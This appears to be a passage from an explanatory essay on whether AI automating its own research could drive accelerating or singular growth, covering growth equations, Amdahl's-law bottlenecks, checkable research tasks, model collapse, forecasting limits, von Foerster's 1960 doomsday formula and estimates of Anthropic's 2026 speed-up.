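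Efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the model more capable, so using the whole thirtyfold gain on speed would cut the run to two days without improving the model's ability. Ord also expects training time to reach a minimum eventually. Some improvements already take only seconds, such as an agent rewriting the software around it, but he thinks these would soon run out if the model itself never changed. Nobody has yet shown how low the minimum is, and a minimum of two days would allow much faster growth than one of three months.

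### What the growing quantity measures

The same growth can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. In chess, for example, a rating gap of 400 points means that the stronger player's odds of winning are ten to one. If a program gains 100 points every year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

A singularity depends less on the choice of scale. If A goes to infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, so a researcher would find the same date with either measure. Ord points out that this no longer holds when one of the measures has a maximum.

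As an AI system makes fewer mistakes, the average time between them can go to infinity while the share of correct answers only rises to 100%. METR's time horizon could likewise become infinite, which would mean that an agent could do tasks like those in METR's test suite perfectly, however long they were. That agent would be very useful, but it might still learn slowly from experience or lack original ideas, and other systems could be far better at harder tasks. An upward bend in the time-horizon curve therefore doesn't mean that everything AI can do is improving in the same way.

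Efficiency has this limitation too. A system with unlimited effective computing power might still do badly in areas where nobody has found a reliable way to score its work. The equation could then correctly describe the growth of A even though the system's abilities remained uneven.

### Four phases

Putting a minimum generation time together with an eventual limit on ability, Ord sketches how a self-improvement process might go:

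1. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a pace they can manage.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the percentage growth rate rises. Growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than in the first phase.
4. Improvements run out, and ability levels off.

Solomonoff's example with a floor passes through the second phase into the third. The sketch assumes that each turn of the loop improves A by the same percentage. If each turn instead added a fixed amount, growth in the third phase would be linear. If the percentage kept rising, growth would stay super-exponential even after the generation time stopped falling.

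METR measured a roughly doubled pace at Anthropic, which would fit the start of the second phase. However, *Iron Makes Iron* reports an objection that the gains seem to come from spending on compute, which is growing even faster. A one-time increase in the growth rate would also look the same at first.

No one knows how much faster the third phase would be than the first. Forethought's 2025 note on the transition cites estimates that automating software research would initially make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, but describes them as very speculative. A tenfold speed-up would fit ten years of human-paced progress into one, even if the shape of the curve did not change. Companies, regulators and safety researchers would then have to deal with a decade's worth of new abilities in that year.

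## Whether weak spots would slow the loop or be repaired by it

The growth equations describe AI's ability with a single number, so they can't represent a system that writes excellent code and chooses poor experiments. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some expect AI to repair whatever it is bad at:

1. Every weakness in AI has a cause that research can fix, such as missing training data or a poor design.
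2. AI will soon do AI research at least as well as people.
3. AI researchers will be faster and far more numerous than human ones, and companies will set them to work on the weaknesses that cost the most.
4. AI will therefore repair its own weaknesses, and quickly.

Others expect the weaknesses to keep AI from taking over the research:

1. AI research needs several skills, including choosing questions and judging whether a result is real.
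2. AI is bad at some of these skills.
3. Being better at the other skills doesn't make up for that.
4. People will therefore have to keep doing part of the research, and the loop will have to wait for them.

The repair argument works only if AI can do the research, and the bottleneck argument is that it can't. But the bottleneck argument is based on what AI is bad at today, and it holds in the long run only if AI stays bad at those things.

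The effect of a weakness on the loop depends largely on which skill is weak. A model that miscounts coffee mugs can still design a training run, so that weakness needn't slow the loop at all. OpenAI's agents usually fail to launch training runs, which slows research, but a launch either works or doesn't, so agents can practise it. A weakness is harder to repair when AI seems to need the skill already in order to teach it, as with judging which question deserves a month of computing time.

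Even then, the teacher doesn't need to have the skill it teaches. The programmers of the best chess engines can't beat them, but the engines can still learn from the results of games because the rules determine who won. An AI with poor research judgement could likewise train a successor with good judgement, if it had a reliable way to score the successor's choices. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the missing skills can be scored reliably, and how much their absence slows research in the meantime.

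### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

The second of these has a simple formula, known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80% of research work ten times as fast, a project that took 100 days takes 20 + 8 = 28 days, so research goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI does that 80% instantly, the project still takes 20 days, and research goes 5 times as fast.

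| Share of the work AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | no limit |

Once AI is fast, extending it to more of the work speeds up research far more than making it faster still. The last few percent matter most, because research can speed up at most 20 times if AI covers 95% of it and 100 times if AI covers 99%. A forecaster who can't tell which share AI will cover could therefore be wrong about the limit by a factor of five.

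Anthropic has started to publish such a figure. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, a steep rise from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. If that 26% took no time and nothing else had changed, the formula would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because supervising takes time.

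*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* applies the same reasoning to a process that is 95% automated, where the slow 5% could be taste, creativity or bureaucracy. AI might find a way of working that avoids the slow steps, but the essay argues that this would take time too. Its example is the Indian drug industry of the 1990s, which got around Western research bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper manufacturing, but still needed years of trial and regulatory work before it changed the market.

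### What eight times as much code implies

Researchers change their mix of work when one part gets faster, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix. If code becomes quick to write, they write more of it and choose projects that need a lot of code and little of whatever is still slow.

In a 2026 analysis of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, Thomas Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In his simplest model, research output is the square root of code multiplied by the square root of everything else, so eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up half the work could at most double research output.

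Kwa then varied how easily extra code can replace other work. Economists measure this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, which is low for left and right shoes and high for butter and margarine. These rows follow from his formulas, assuming that researchers divide their time so as to get the most research done:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output |
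|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (they replace each other poorly) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 (the square-root model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (they replace each other well) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

The answer barely changes with how useful extra code is. If extra code is of little use without other work, researchers must have moved most of their time out of coding, so coding must have sped up enormously to yield eight times as much code. If it is very useful, they must have moved time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the same increase.

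The eightfold figure is also evidence against a strict bottleneck. If projects needed code and other work in fixed proportions, Anthropic's researchers could at most have doubled their useful code, because they could at most have doubled the time they spent on other work.

That conclusion assumes the extra code is useful, and some of it surely isn't. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by Kwa's rough central figure of 1.8 reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4-fold and the research gain to about 2.1. One colleague suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that half of what remains might have very little value. The square-root model then gives a research gain of 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, which seems a little high given how easy it now is to write unneeded code.

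Speeding up researchers doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because experiments also need chips. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that doubling the pace of AI progress would take researchers working about 5 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly ten times the speed-up it had observed, which would be about 40 times. The gap between these estimates matters much more than whether the code figure implies 2.1 or 2.8.

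### When the slow part shrinks

The other reply to the bottleneck argument is that the part AI can't do keeps shrinking. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of research judgement. The company found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher took an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only what had happened up to then, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared Claude's choice with the researcher's. It preferred the choice of November 2025's best model 51% of the time, and that of April 2026's best model 64% of the time.

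Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the test can't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The test is better evidence that Claude's judgement has improved, since the newer model did better than the older one against the same human choices.

Anthropic expects progress to compound even if people go on choosing the research directions, a task it estimates at a single-digit percentage of the work. By Amdahl's law, if people keep 5% of the work, research can go up to 20 times as fast, but this would be a one-time gain. Once AI did the other 95% almost instantly, further improvements to it would add little, and research could keep accelerating only if people's share also shrank.

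That can happen suddenly. In *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick describes a team that used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are exhaustive summaries of medical studies. The work took two days instead of about twelve work-years, and the AI was more accurate than the human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. Those gaps caused less than 1% of the errors, but an expert was still needed because of them.

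Mollick borrows the term "reverse salient" from Thomas Hughes, a historian of electrical systems, who used it for the one problem holding back a whole system. Companies concentrate on such problems, and when they solve one, everything it held back improves at once. For example, models could summarise a book well long before they could make good slides about it, because they had to draw each slide by writing code. Then Google released an image model that could draw legible text, and the slides improved almost immediately.

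Suppose AI does 95% of research instantly, and people spend 4% of the original time judging results and 1% choosing directions. Research then goes 20 times as fast. It stays at that speed while AI gets better at the work it already does, then jumps to 100 times the original speed when AI learns to judge results instantly too. A company could therefore see no acceleration for a year and then a fivefold jump when AI gains a single skill.

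Some bottlenecks don't depend on what AI can do. Recruiting and monitoring patients for a drug trial takes time, however good the drug's designer is. Mollick expects many jumps in AI ability, but points out that every one so far has left new weak spots where people are needed.

### Which parts of AI research a program can check

How much of the slow part AI can take over depends largely on whether developers can score the work, because reinforcement learning improves checkable skills fastest. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* assumes that much of AI research reduces to software engineering, which is far truer of some parts than of others.

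Making code faster is the easiest to check, because you only need to time the code and test that its output hasn't changed. Anthropic asks every new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small network. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the starting speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the starting speed.

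In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential that they recovered. Two researchers had recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, so the agents had made less progress on the underlying problem than their score suggested.

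Architectures take much more resources to check, because a design that helps a small network may not help a large one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to verify, such as running finished models more efficiently, and least with work like designing architectures. They show that growth could speed up and then stall as a result.

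Suppose training a model depends on two processes, each using 1 unit of computing power. If AI makes one of them 10 times as efficient, the total falls from 2 units to 1.1. Even a 1,000-fold improvement would only lower it to 1.001, so training can't become more than twice as efficient unless the other process improves too. A component can also have limited room for improvement. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already uses 50% of their capacity, better code can at most double that share.

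Choosing what to work on looks like the hardest part to score, but companies have run many thousands of experiments and know how they turned out. A developer can show a model the proposals for those experiments, ask which ones will work, and check its answers immediately. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI predicted which research ideas would work better than human experts did in some situations.

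This makes ordinary research judgement easier to train than sceptics usually think. It helps less with the rarest kind of judgement, because finished experiments cover only ideas that somebody thought worth trying, and nobody can score a model's opinion of a new approach until a person or an AI has spent months developing it.

### Lossy self-improvement

*Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) gives one of the most detailed accounts of what would slow the loop. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, accepted in March 2026 that models were becoming central to their own development, but he expected three kinds of friction to make progress look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

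One problem is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single error score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once, and a better score doesn't always make a model more useful. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse elsewhere. He also remembers the excitement during his doctorate about software that would design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job.

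Lambert also argues that extra agents help less and less. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents working in parallel, and some can use thirty or forty, but very few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AI managers to run into the same problem, since copies of one model tend to produce similar ideas. Finally, he expects people to go on deciding who gets the computing power, and doubts that any company would let an AI decide how to use billions of dollars' worth of it.

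The point about narrow scores is the strongest, and the agents whose 97% result didn't transfer are a good example. The point about numbers is weaker now. Mint reported that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August, so companies have found ways to keep far more agents busy than people could direct one by one. Busy agents may still produce little. The friction over computing power is a choice, and a company that thought it was losing a race might choose differently.

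Lambert's prediction about the shape of progress also doesn't follow from his frictions alone. If AI researchers lose half of their effort to repetition and false leads, the loop is weaker, but it still speeds up if what remains is strong enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration, without more people or chips, if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, and they think it has been rising. To reach the threshold, the loop would have to become about 1.7 times as strong, compared with the 5 to 10 times that Naam calculates. Both estimates rely on thin data, and they differ on whether the threshold is close.

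### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks that are easy to verify, so in their view these tests make such automation look nearer than it is. In their own open-ended test, leading agents had to produce research papers, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

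The rejections show that there was a gap in mid-2026, but showing that it is growing requires comparing rates of progress. Epoch AI compared them on four measures of ability and found that progress had accelerated on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress continued at a steady rate on the fourth, WeirdML, in which a model has to solve unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. This fits the idea of a widening gap, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could have gone undetected. WeirdML is also a coding test that a program can score, which suggests that progress depends on what companies choose to train for as well as what they can check.

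Anthropic's figures suggest otherwise. On the most open-ended problems its staff give Claude Code, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But another copy of Claude judged the sessions, and staff may have changed what they asked for. These are also engineering problems, which can be solved without producing a new idea. Both findings can be true if AI is improving quickly at open-ended work and even more quickly at checkable work.

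The main practical answer to Kapoor and colleagues is that developers keep making more work checkable. They build training environments for one job after another, each with a copy of the software used in the job, a set of tasks, and tests or rubrics to score the results. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) assesses every occupation in the US economy by whether AI could learn its tasks this way, instead of by what AI can already do, because the two can differ a great deal.

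In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a supplier reports that experts put 2.5 million hours into this work in a single quarter. That is about 4,800 people working full time. The supplier also describes people as central to building the environments. It has an interest in the method's success, but none in exaggerating how much human labour the method takes.

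This is good evidence that companies can repair weak spots one occupation at a time, but weaker evidence that AI will do the repairing. For that, agents would have to build the environments themselves, which researchers are working on. *Agent World Model*, from Microsoft, generates synthetic environments for training agents, and *UI-Mate* automates the writing of practice tasks. An agent can copy an accounting program quite easily, but it is harder for the agent to tell which of two tidy sets of accounts a good accountant would refuse to sign.

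### When models learn from their own output

If AI makes the tasks, the answers and the scores, its successors will learn mostly from text that no person wrote. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* in 2024 that training on such text can badly degrade a model, an effect they called model collapse. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used its output to train the next copy, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model responded with a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

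When models learn from the output of earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose that 1% of documents mention some fact, and each model learns only from 100 documents written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of the 100 mentions it, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn it. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain far rarer facts. Errors also build up, because each model's training data includes the previous model's mistakes.

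Collapse depends on discarding the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues analysed a simple statistical model. Its error grew in proportion to the number of rounds when each round's output replaced the earlier data, but never exceeded about 1.6 times its starting value when the output was added to the earlier data. AI companies have no reason to delete their human-written text, so this kind of collapse is unlikely to stop the loop.

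A reliable check also prevents errors from building up. A proof that Lean accepts is valid whoever wrote it, so a model can safely learn from millions of such proofs. But the check doesn't preserve variety, and a model that trains only on its own successful proofs may come to rely on a few methods.

The harder case is a model that has to judge its own work. This can still help, because judging is often easier than producing. Most people can tell a good joke from a bad one, even if they can't write a good one. But the improvement has a limit. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Acting as its own judge, it accepts all 60 right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones, so 83% of the 72 answers it accepts are right. If the next model learns to answer exactly like those 72, it will be right 83% of the time. But the judge accepts all its remaining mistakes, so another round with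 the same judge won't improve it further.

To go further, the judge has to improve too. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Yuda Song and colleagues measured how much models gain by filtering their own answers, and found that one version of this gain rises steadily with the computing power used in pretraining. So a bigger model may start the process again from a higher level. The judge can also learn from real results. If a model rates an architecture as promising and a large training run shows that it isn't, the next judge can learn from that result. The loop can therefore keep improving its research judgement, but only as quickly as real results arrive.

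### Three ways it could go

These mechanisms could combine in at least three ways. In a stalled loop, AI takes over the easy parts of research, and progress speeds up until it settles at a rate limited by people or experiments. In a loop that improves only AI's strengths, AI gets rapidly better at AI research and other work with quick, reliable scores, while its other abilities grow at roughly the old pace. In a loop that repairs weaknesses, the AI systems doing research find and fix weak spots, including those unrelated to AI research.

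| Outcome | What would show up early |
|---|---|
| Stalled loop | Agent hours and lines of code keep rising, but the growth of the capability index stops speeding up. Finished experiments wait longer for a person to look at them. The share of research that AI leads levels off. |
| Higher peaks only | Training gets cheaper and scores in maths and coding accelerate. Tests that no company trains for keep their old slope, and reviewers go on rejecting AI's papers. Every new occupation takes as many expert hours as the last. |
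| Gaps filled | Scores rise on new tests that nobody has trained for. Expert hours per occupation fall sharply. Skills learned in environments built by AI carry over to real work, and weaknesses that outsiders report disappear without a special effort. |

Cunningham and colleagues explain how the loop could improve AI's strongest abilities without fixing its weak spots. The loop only requires AI to be good at finding better algorithms. More efficient algorithms would normally improve other abilities too, but the benefit could fade where progress depends on data that AI can't generate. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish AI research, where agents can test a change quickly, from fields such as biology.

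The evidence so far fits this middle outcome best. AI research is digital, AI companies know it better than any other work, and they profit directly from automating it. The abilities that have accelerated most are also close to the ones it needs. A stall is still possible. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists who worked on the growth-spurt analysis wrote that any of several limits could end an acceleration early: too little data, too little computing power, too few experiments, or skills that help with only some algorithms. They found no overwhelming evidence for any of these, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

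A system that became superb at AI research might discover how to learn a job from a few weeks of experience, as a new employee does. That would repair many weak spots at once, without a separate training environment for each occupation. If it didn't discover this, it could still build the environments one by one, and the gaps would close first in desk work with quick feedback.

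## Why a steepening curve is hard to extrapolate

The data could show the same upward bend at first whether a self-improvement loop later stalls, improves only AI's strengths or repairs its weaknesses. How far researchers can extrapolate the bend depends more on how well they understand its cause than on how steep it is.

A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes has about a billion descendants after ten hours. The growth is very steep, but a biologist who knows the doubling time can forecast it easily. She'll go wrong if she has the doubling time wrong, if the food runs out sooner than she expects, or if she estimates the number of bacteria from the cloudiness of the liquid, which stops being a good guide once the liquid is dense with cells. People who forecast AI progress face all three problems, because they don't know the growth exponent, the limits or the right measure.

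### Small differences in the exponent

Take the growth equation again, dA/dt = kA^r, with k at 1 per year and a starting level of 1.

| r | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 4 years | Reaches 1,000 | Reaches 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.61 | 2.5 | 19 | year 14.9 | year 74 |
| 1.0 | 1.65 | 2.7 | 55 | year 6.9 | year 13.8 |
| 1.2 | 1.69 | 3.1 | 3,125 | year 3.7 | year 4.7 |

After six months, the highest level is only 5% above the lowest, a difference that few measures of AI are precise enough to detect. After four years, the highest is 165 times the lowest. By the time the data clearly show which curve is right, much of the growth people wanted to forecast has already happened.

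If r is known, though, it gets easier to forecast when the level will become very high as the curve steepens. At an r of 1.2, the level reaches a thousand after 3.7 years, a million after 4.7 and a billion after 4.9, so the dates of very high levels bunch together. Suppose a forecaster has r right but k is 5% higher than she thinks. The level then reaches a million less than three months earlier than she expected. But her forecast for the level after 4.5 years would be 100,000, when the actual level would be about 2 million.

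So we can sometimes predict fairly precisely when AI will be far beyond this level, even when we can't predict how good it will be on a given date. But we need to know r to do this. If r is 1.1 instead of 1.2, the millionfold level comes in year 7.5, nearly three years later. Published estimates of the software loop's strength differ by much more than 0.1, and they fall on both sides of the threshold.

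### What a stretch of data can't settle

Better measurements would help only up to a point. In his Forethought paper, Toby Ord proves that nobody can tell from growth over a finite period whether a process will reach infinity, unless they assume a formula for its later growth.

Let f(A) be the speed of growth at level A. The process takes 1/f(A) of a year to gain each further unit, so the time it needs to climb from its starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all those waits:

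t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

A singularity occurs if this total is finite. The levels researchers have measured add only a finite amount to it, so whether the total is finite depends entirely on levels nobody has reached yet.

For example, suppose one process has an r of 1.2 until it reaches 1,000, and an r of 1 after that. For 3.7 years it seems to be heading for infinity, but then it settles into doubling about every two months and never gets there. Another process has an r of 0.8 until it reaches 1,000, and then an r of 1.2. Its percentage growth slows for almost 15 years, yet it reaches infinity about 20 years after that. Someone who measured both processes perfectly up to 1,000 and assumed r would stay the same would mispredict both.

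Ord still counts an exponent above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as evidence against it. He would also look at how the exponent has been changing and how far the generation time can fall. But the outcome is extremely sensitive to small differences near the threshold, and existing measures of AI's abilities are rough.

### A straight line on one scale, an exponential on another

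The exponent also depends on the measure chosen. In chess, when a player's rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a given opponent rise exponentially. The same improvement can look like increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another.

If A grows with an r of 1.2, a researcher who measures the square of A will find an exponent of 1.1, while one who measures its square root will find 1.4. Both exponents are above 1, and both researchers will calculate the same date for the singularity. But neither can use the other's exponent with their own measure. Likewise, a researcher modeling software efficiency can't simply use an exponent estimated from benchmark scores.

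The two best-known measures of AI progress have this problem. Epoch AI fits trends directly to its capability index, but fits them to the logarithm of METR's time horizons because that makes the trend roughly straight. At recent rates, each doubling of the time horizon goes with a gain of roughly three to five points on the index, so the same progress is a straight line on a chart of the index and an exponential on a chart of the horizon in hours. If the logarithm of the time horizon started growing exponentially, the horizon in hours would be growing double-exponentially.

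A total can also grow super-exponentially when each of its parts grows only exponentially. In spring 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total's growth rate rose as Anthropic became a larger share of it.

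If a company that grows 3.5-fold a year starts with revenue of 10, and one that grows tenfold a year starts with 1, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company has sped up. The combined growth rate keeps rising towards tenfold and levels off there, so anyone who extrapolated the steepening would predict too much growth.

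### Old data in a fast process

A speed-up also makes data go out of date faster. If AI research goes ten times as fast, a measurement from three months ago is as outdated as one from two and a half years ago would be at the old pace. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were released about that far apart.

A constant delay does little harm to a forecast of steady exponential growth, because the forecaster can correct for it by the same factor every time. In the example with k at 1, a three-month-old figure is always 22% too low if r is 1. If r is 1.2, it is 26% too low after one year and 67% after four. The slope is outdated too, so the projection starts too low and rises too slowly.

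Some of this delay already exists. METR's study of Anthropic drew on models that the company hadn't released, and The Indian Express reports that three of them finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. The study came out on November 5. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old rate, it had made about as much progress in the four months since July as it used to make in eight, and the public still couldn't test the July model.

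The redactions also make forecasting harder. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public can see an estimate of how fast progress has been, but little of the evidence forecasters need most, on whether it can continue.

### The population that was due to become infinite

The best-known forecast of this kind reached its end date in November 2026. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) recounts that they used 24 estimates of the world's population over about 2,000 years and found that it had been growing faster than exponentially. Their formula for the population divides about 179 billion by the 0.99th power of the number of years left until late 2026. Halving the years left therefore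 almost doubles the population, and on the last day the formula gives infinity.

Von Foerster didn't expect that to happen. The date was his 115th birthday. Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* explains that he wanted to draw attention to population growth and proposed controlling it, for example with high taxes on families with more than two children.

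The formula had a plausible mechanism. Von Foerster argued that people, unlike most animals, communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can get better at supporting itself. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev told the Austrian press that the model agreed extraordinarily well with the data from 1600 to about the mid-twentieth century.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
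| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula continued to fit the population long after its mechanism had failed. The population's growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen points out in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster*. Yet in the 1970s and 1980s the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts, and the population fell behind it only from about 1993. One reason is that the population had been slightly ahead of the formula, so slower growth took decades to bring it below. By 1993 the formula required growth of almost 3% a year, about twice the actual rate.

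The level kept matching the model for thirty years after the growth rate stopped rising, so checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem much earlier than checking only the level. For AI, a capability score that matches a super-exponential forecast is therefore weaker evidence for the forecast than a growth rate that keeps rising as the forecast requires.

The loop broke because people had fewer children. Larger populations could still produce more ideas, but the gains no longer led to more people. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, according to IBTimes UK. The economist Javier Birchenall accepts von Foerster's mathematics but faults him for turning a temporary demographic change into a universal law, Tiroler Tageszeitung reports.

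Self-improving AI has a similar weakness. Its progress speeds up only if companies keep turning better AI into more AI research. They have done that on a large scale for only a few years, whereas von Foerster's population curve fit well for three centuries.

### What forecasters expected from AI research

In August 2025, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reported a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about effective compute, which combines the gains from bigger training runs and better algorithms. For example, a model has four times the effective compute if it is trained with twice the computing power, on algorithms that need half as much for the same result.

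Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, a threefold acceleration. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. Both groups thought that improvements after the main training run were the part of progress most likely to speed up sharply, and that growth in physical computing power was unlikely to do so.

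METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. METR concluded that seeing this happen would resolve most of the disagreement, but nearly all the change came from the superforecasters. The experts' answers barely changed, either because they already expected AI to do that well or because they didn't think it would matter much. The experts gave much more weight to another hypothetical. If an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, they thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained very sceptical.

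The superforecasters and experts agreed about the curve but also disagreed about its consequences. The superforecasters gave each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, a chance below 0.5%, while the experts' median for each was above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed a tenfold acceleration.

There were 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have come out differently. Nobody can score the main forecast yet. METR later found that the pace had roughly doubled, but that finding covers one company and is based on a capability index, so it doesn't show whether effective compute is growing three times as fast.

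Forecasts of the 2026 speed-up are easier to check, and the best-known ones were probably too low. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected progress to be 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast. In the spring, Todd thought AI was making researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and therefore progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was about 2.

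The comparison exaggerates the error, because METR's figure includes causes other than AI. If AI caused 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2, and AI multiplied that by about 1.6. METR also wouldn't have been surprised if the total were as low as 1.3, which is the top of Greenblatt's range. Still, three successive estimates of Anthropic's pace in the autumn were at least 1.5, then 1.7, then 1.9, and the last included newer unreleased models.

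Forecasts of time horizons had also been too low. The post *METR Time Horizons* describes how the doubling time fell from seven months to three and a half. Its chart includes a third possibility, in which growth slows back to the old rate by the end of 2026. Over two years, time horizons would grow 116-fold at the faster rate and 11-fold at the slower one. A forecaster who can't tell whether the change is temporary is therefore uncertain by about a factor of ten, even if growth doesn't accelerate further.

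Disagreement about AI's current effect on productivity can move a forecast by years. In an Anthropic survey, staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research in April 2026, guessed the figure was about 1.55 times. He wrote that if he came to believe the survey, his median estimate for when AI would fully automate coding would fall from 4 years away to 1.3, and his estimate for when AI would match human researchers across AI research would fall from 5 years to 2.5.

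### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and triples its pace by January 2027. A rapid takeoff follows later that year.

Mowshowitz thinks METR's result is several months ahead of that timeline, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But the figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measured overall progress on well-specified tasks, while the scenario estimates only AI's contribution to algorithmic progress. If we count only AI's contribution, a factor of about 1.6, Anthropic looks close to the scenario's figure for early 2026 and behind where a steady rise towards three would have put it by October. With the full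 factor of 1.9, it looks closer to schedule. However, if the computing power spent on training kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than overall progress did, which supports Mowshowitz's view.

Progress "about twice as fast in late 2026" neither confirms nor refutes the scenario's later chapters, because many curves pass through that point, including ones that level off soon afterwards. A few months earlier, the same evidence had pointed the other way. Todd reports that in spring 2026 the team's newer forecasting model, with Kokotajlo's median settings, still put takeoff about two years away.

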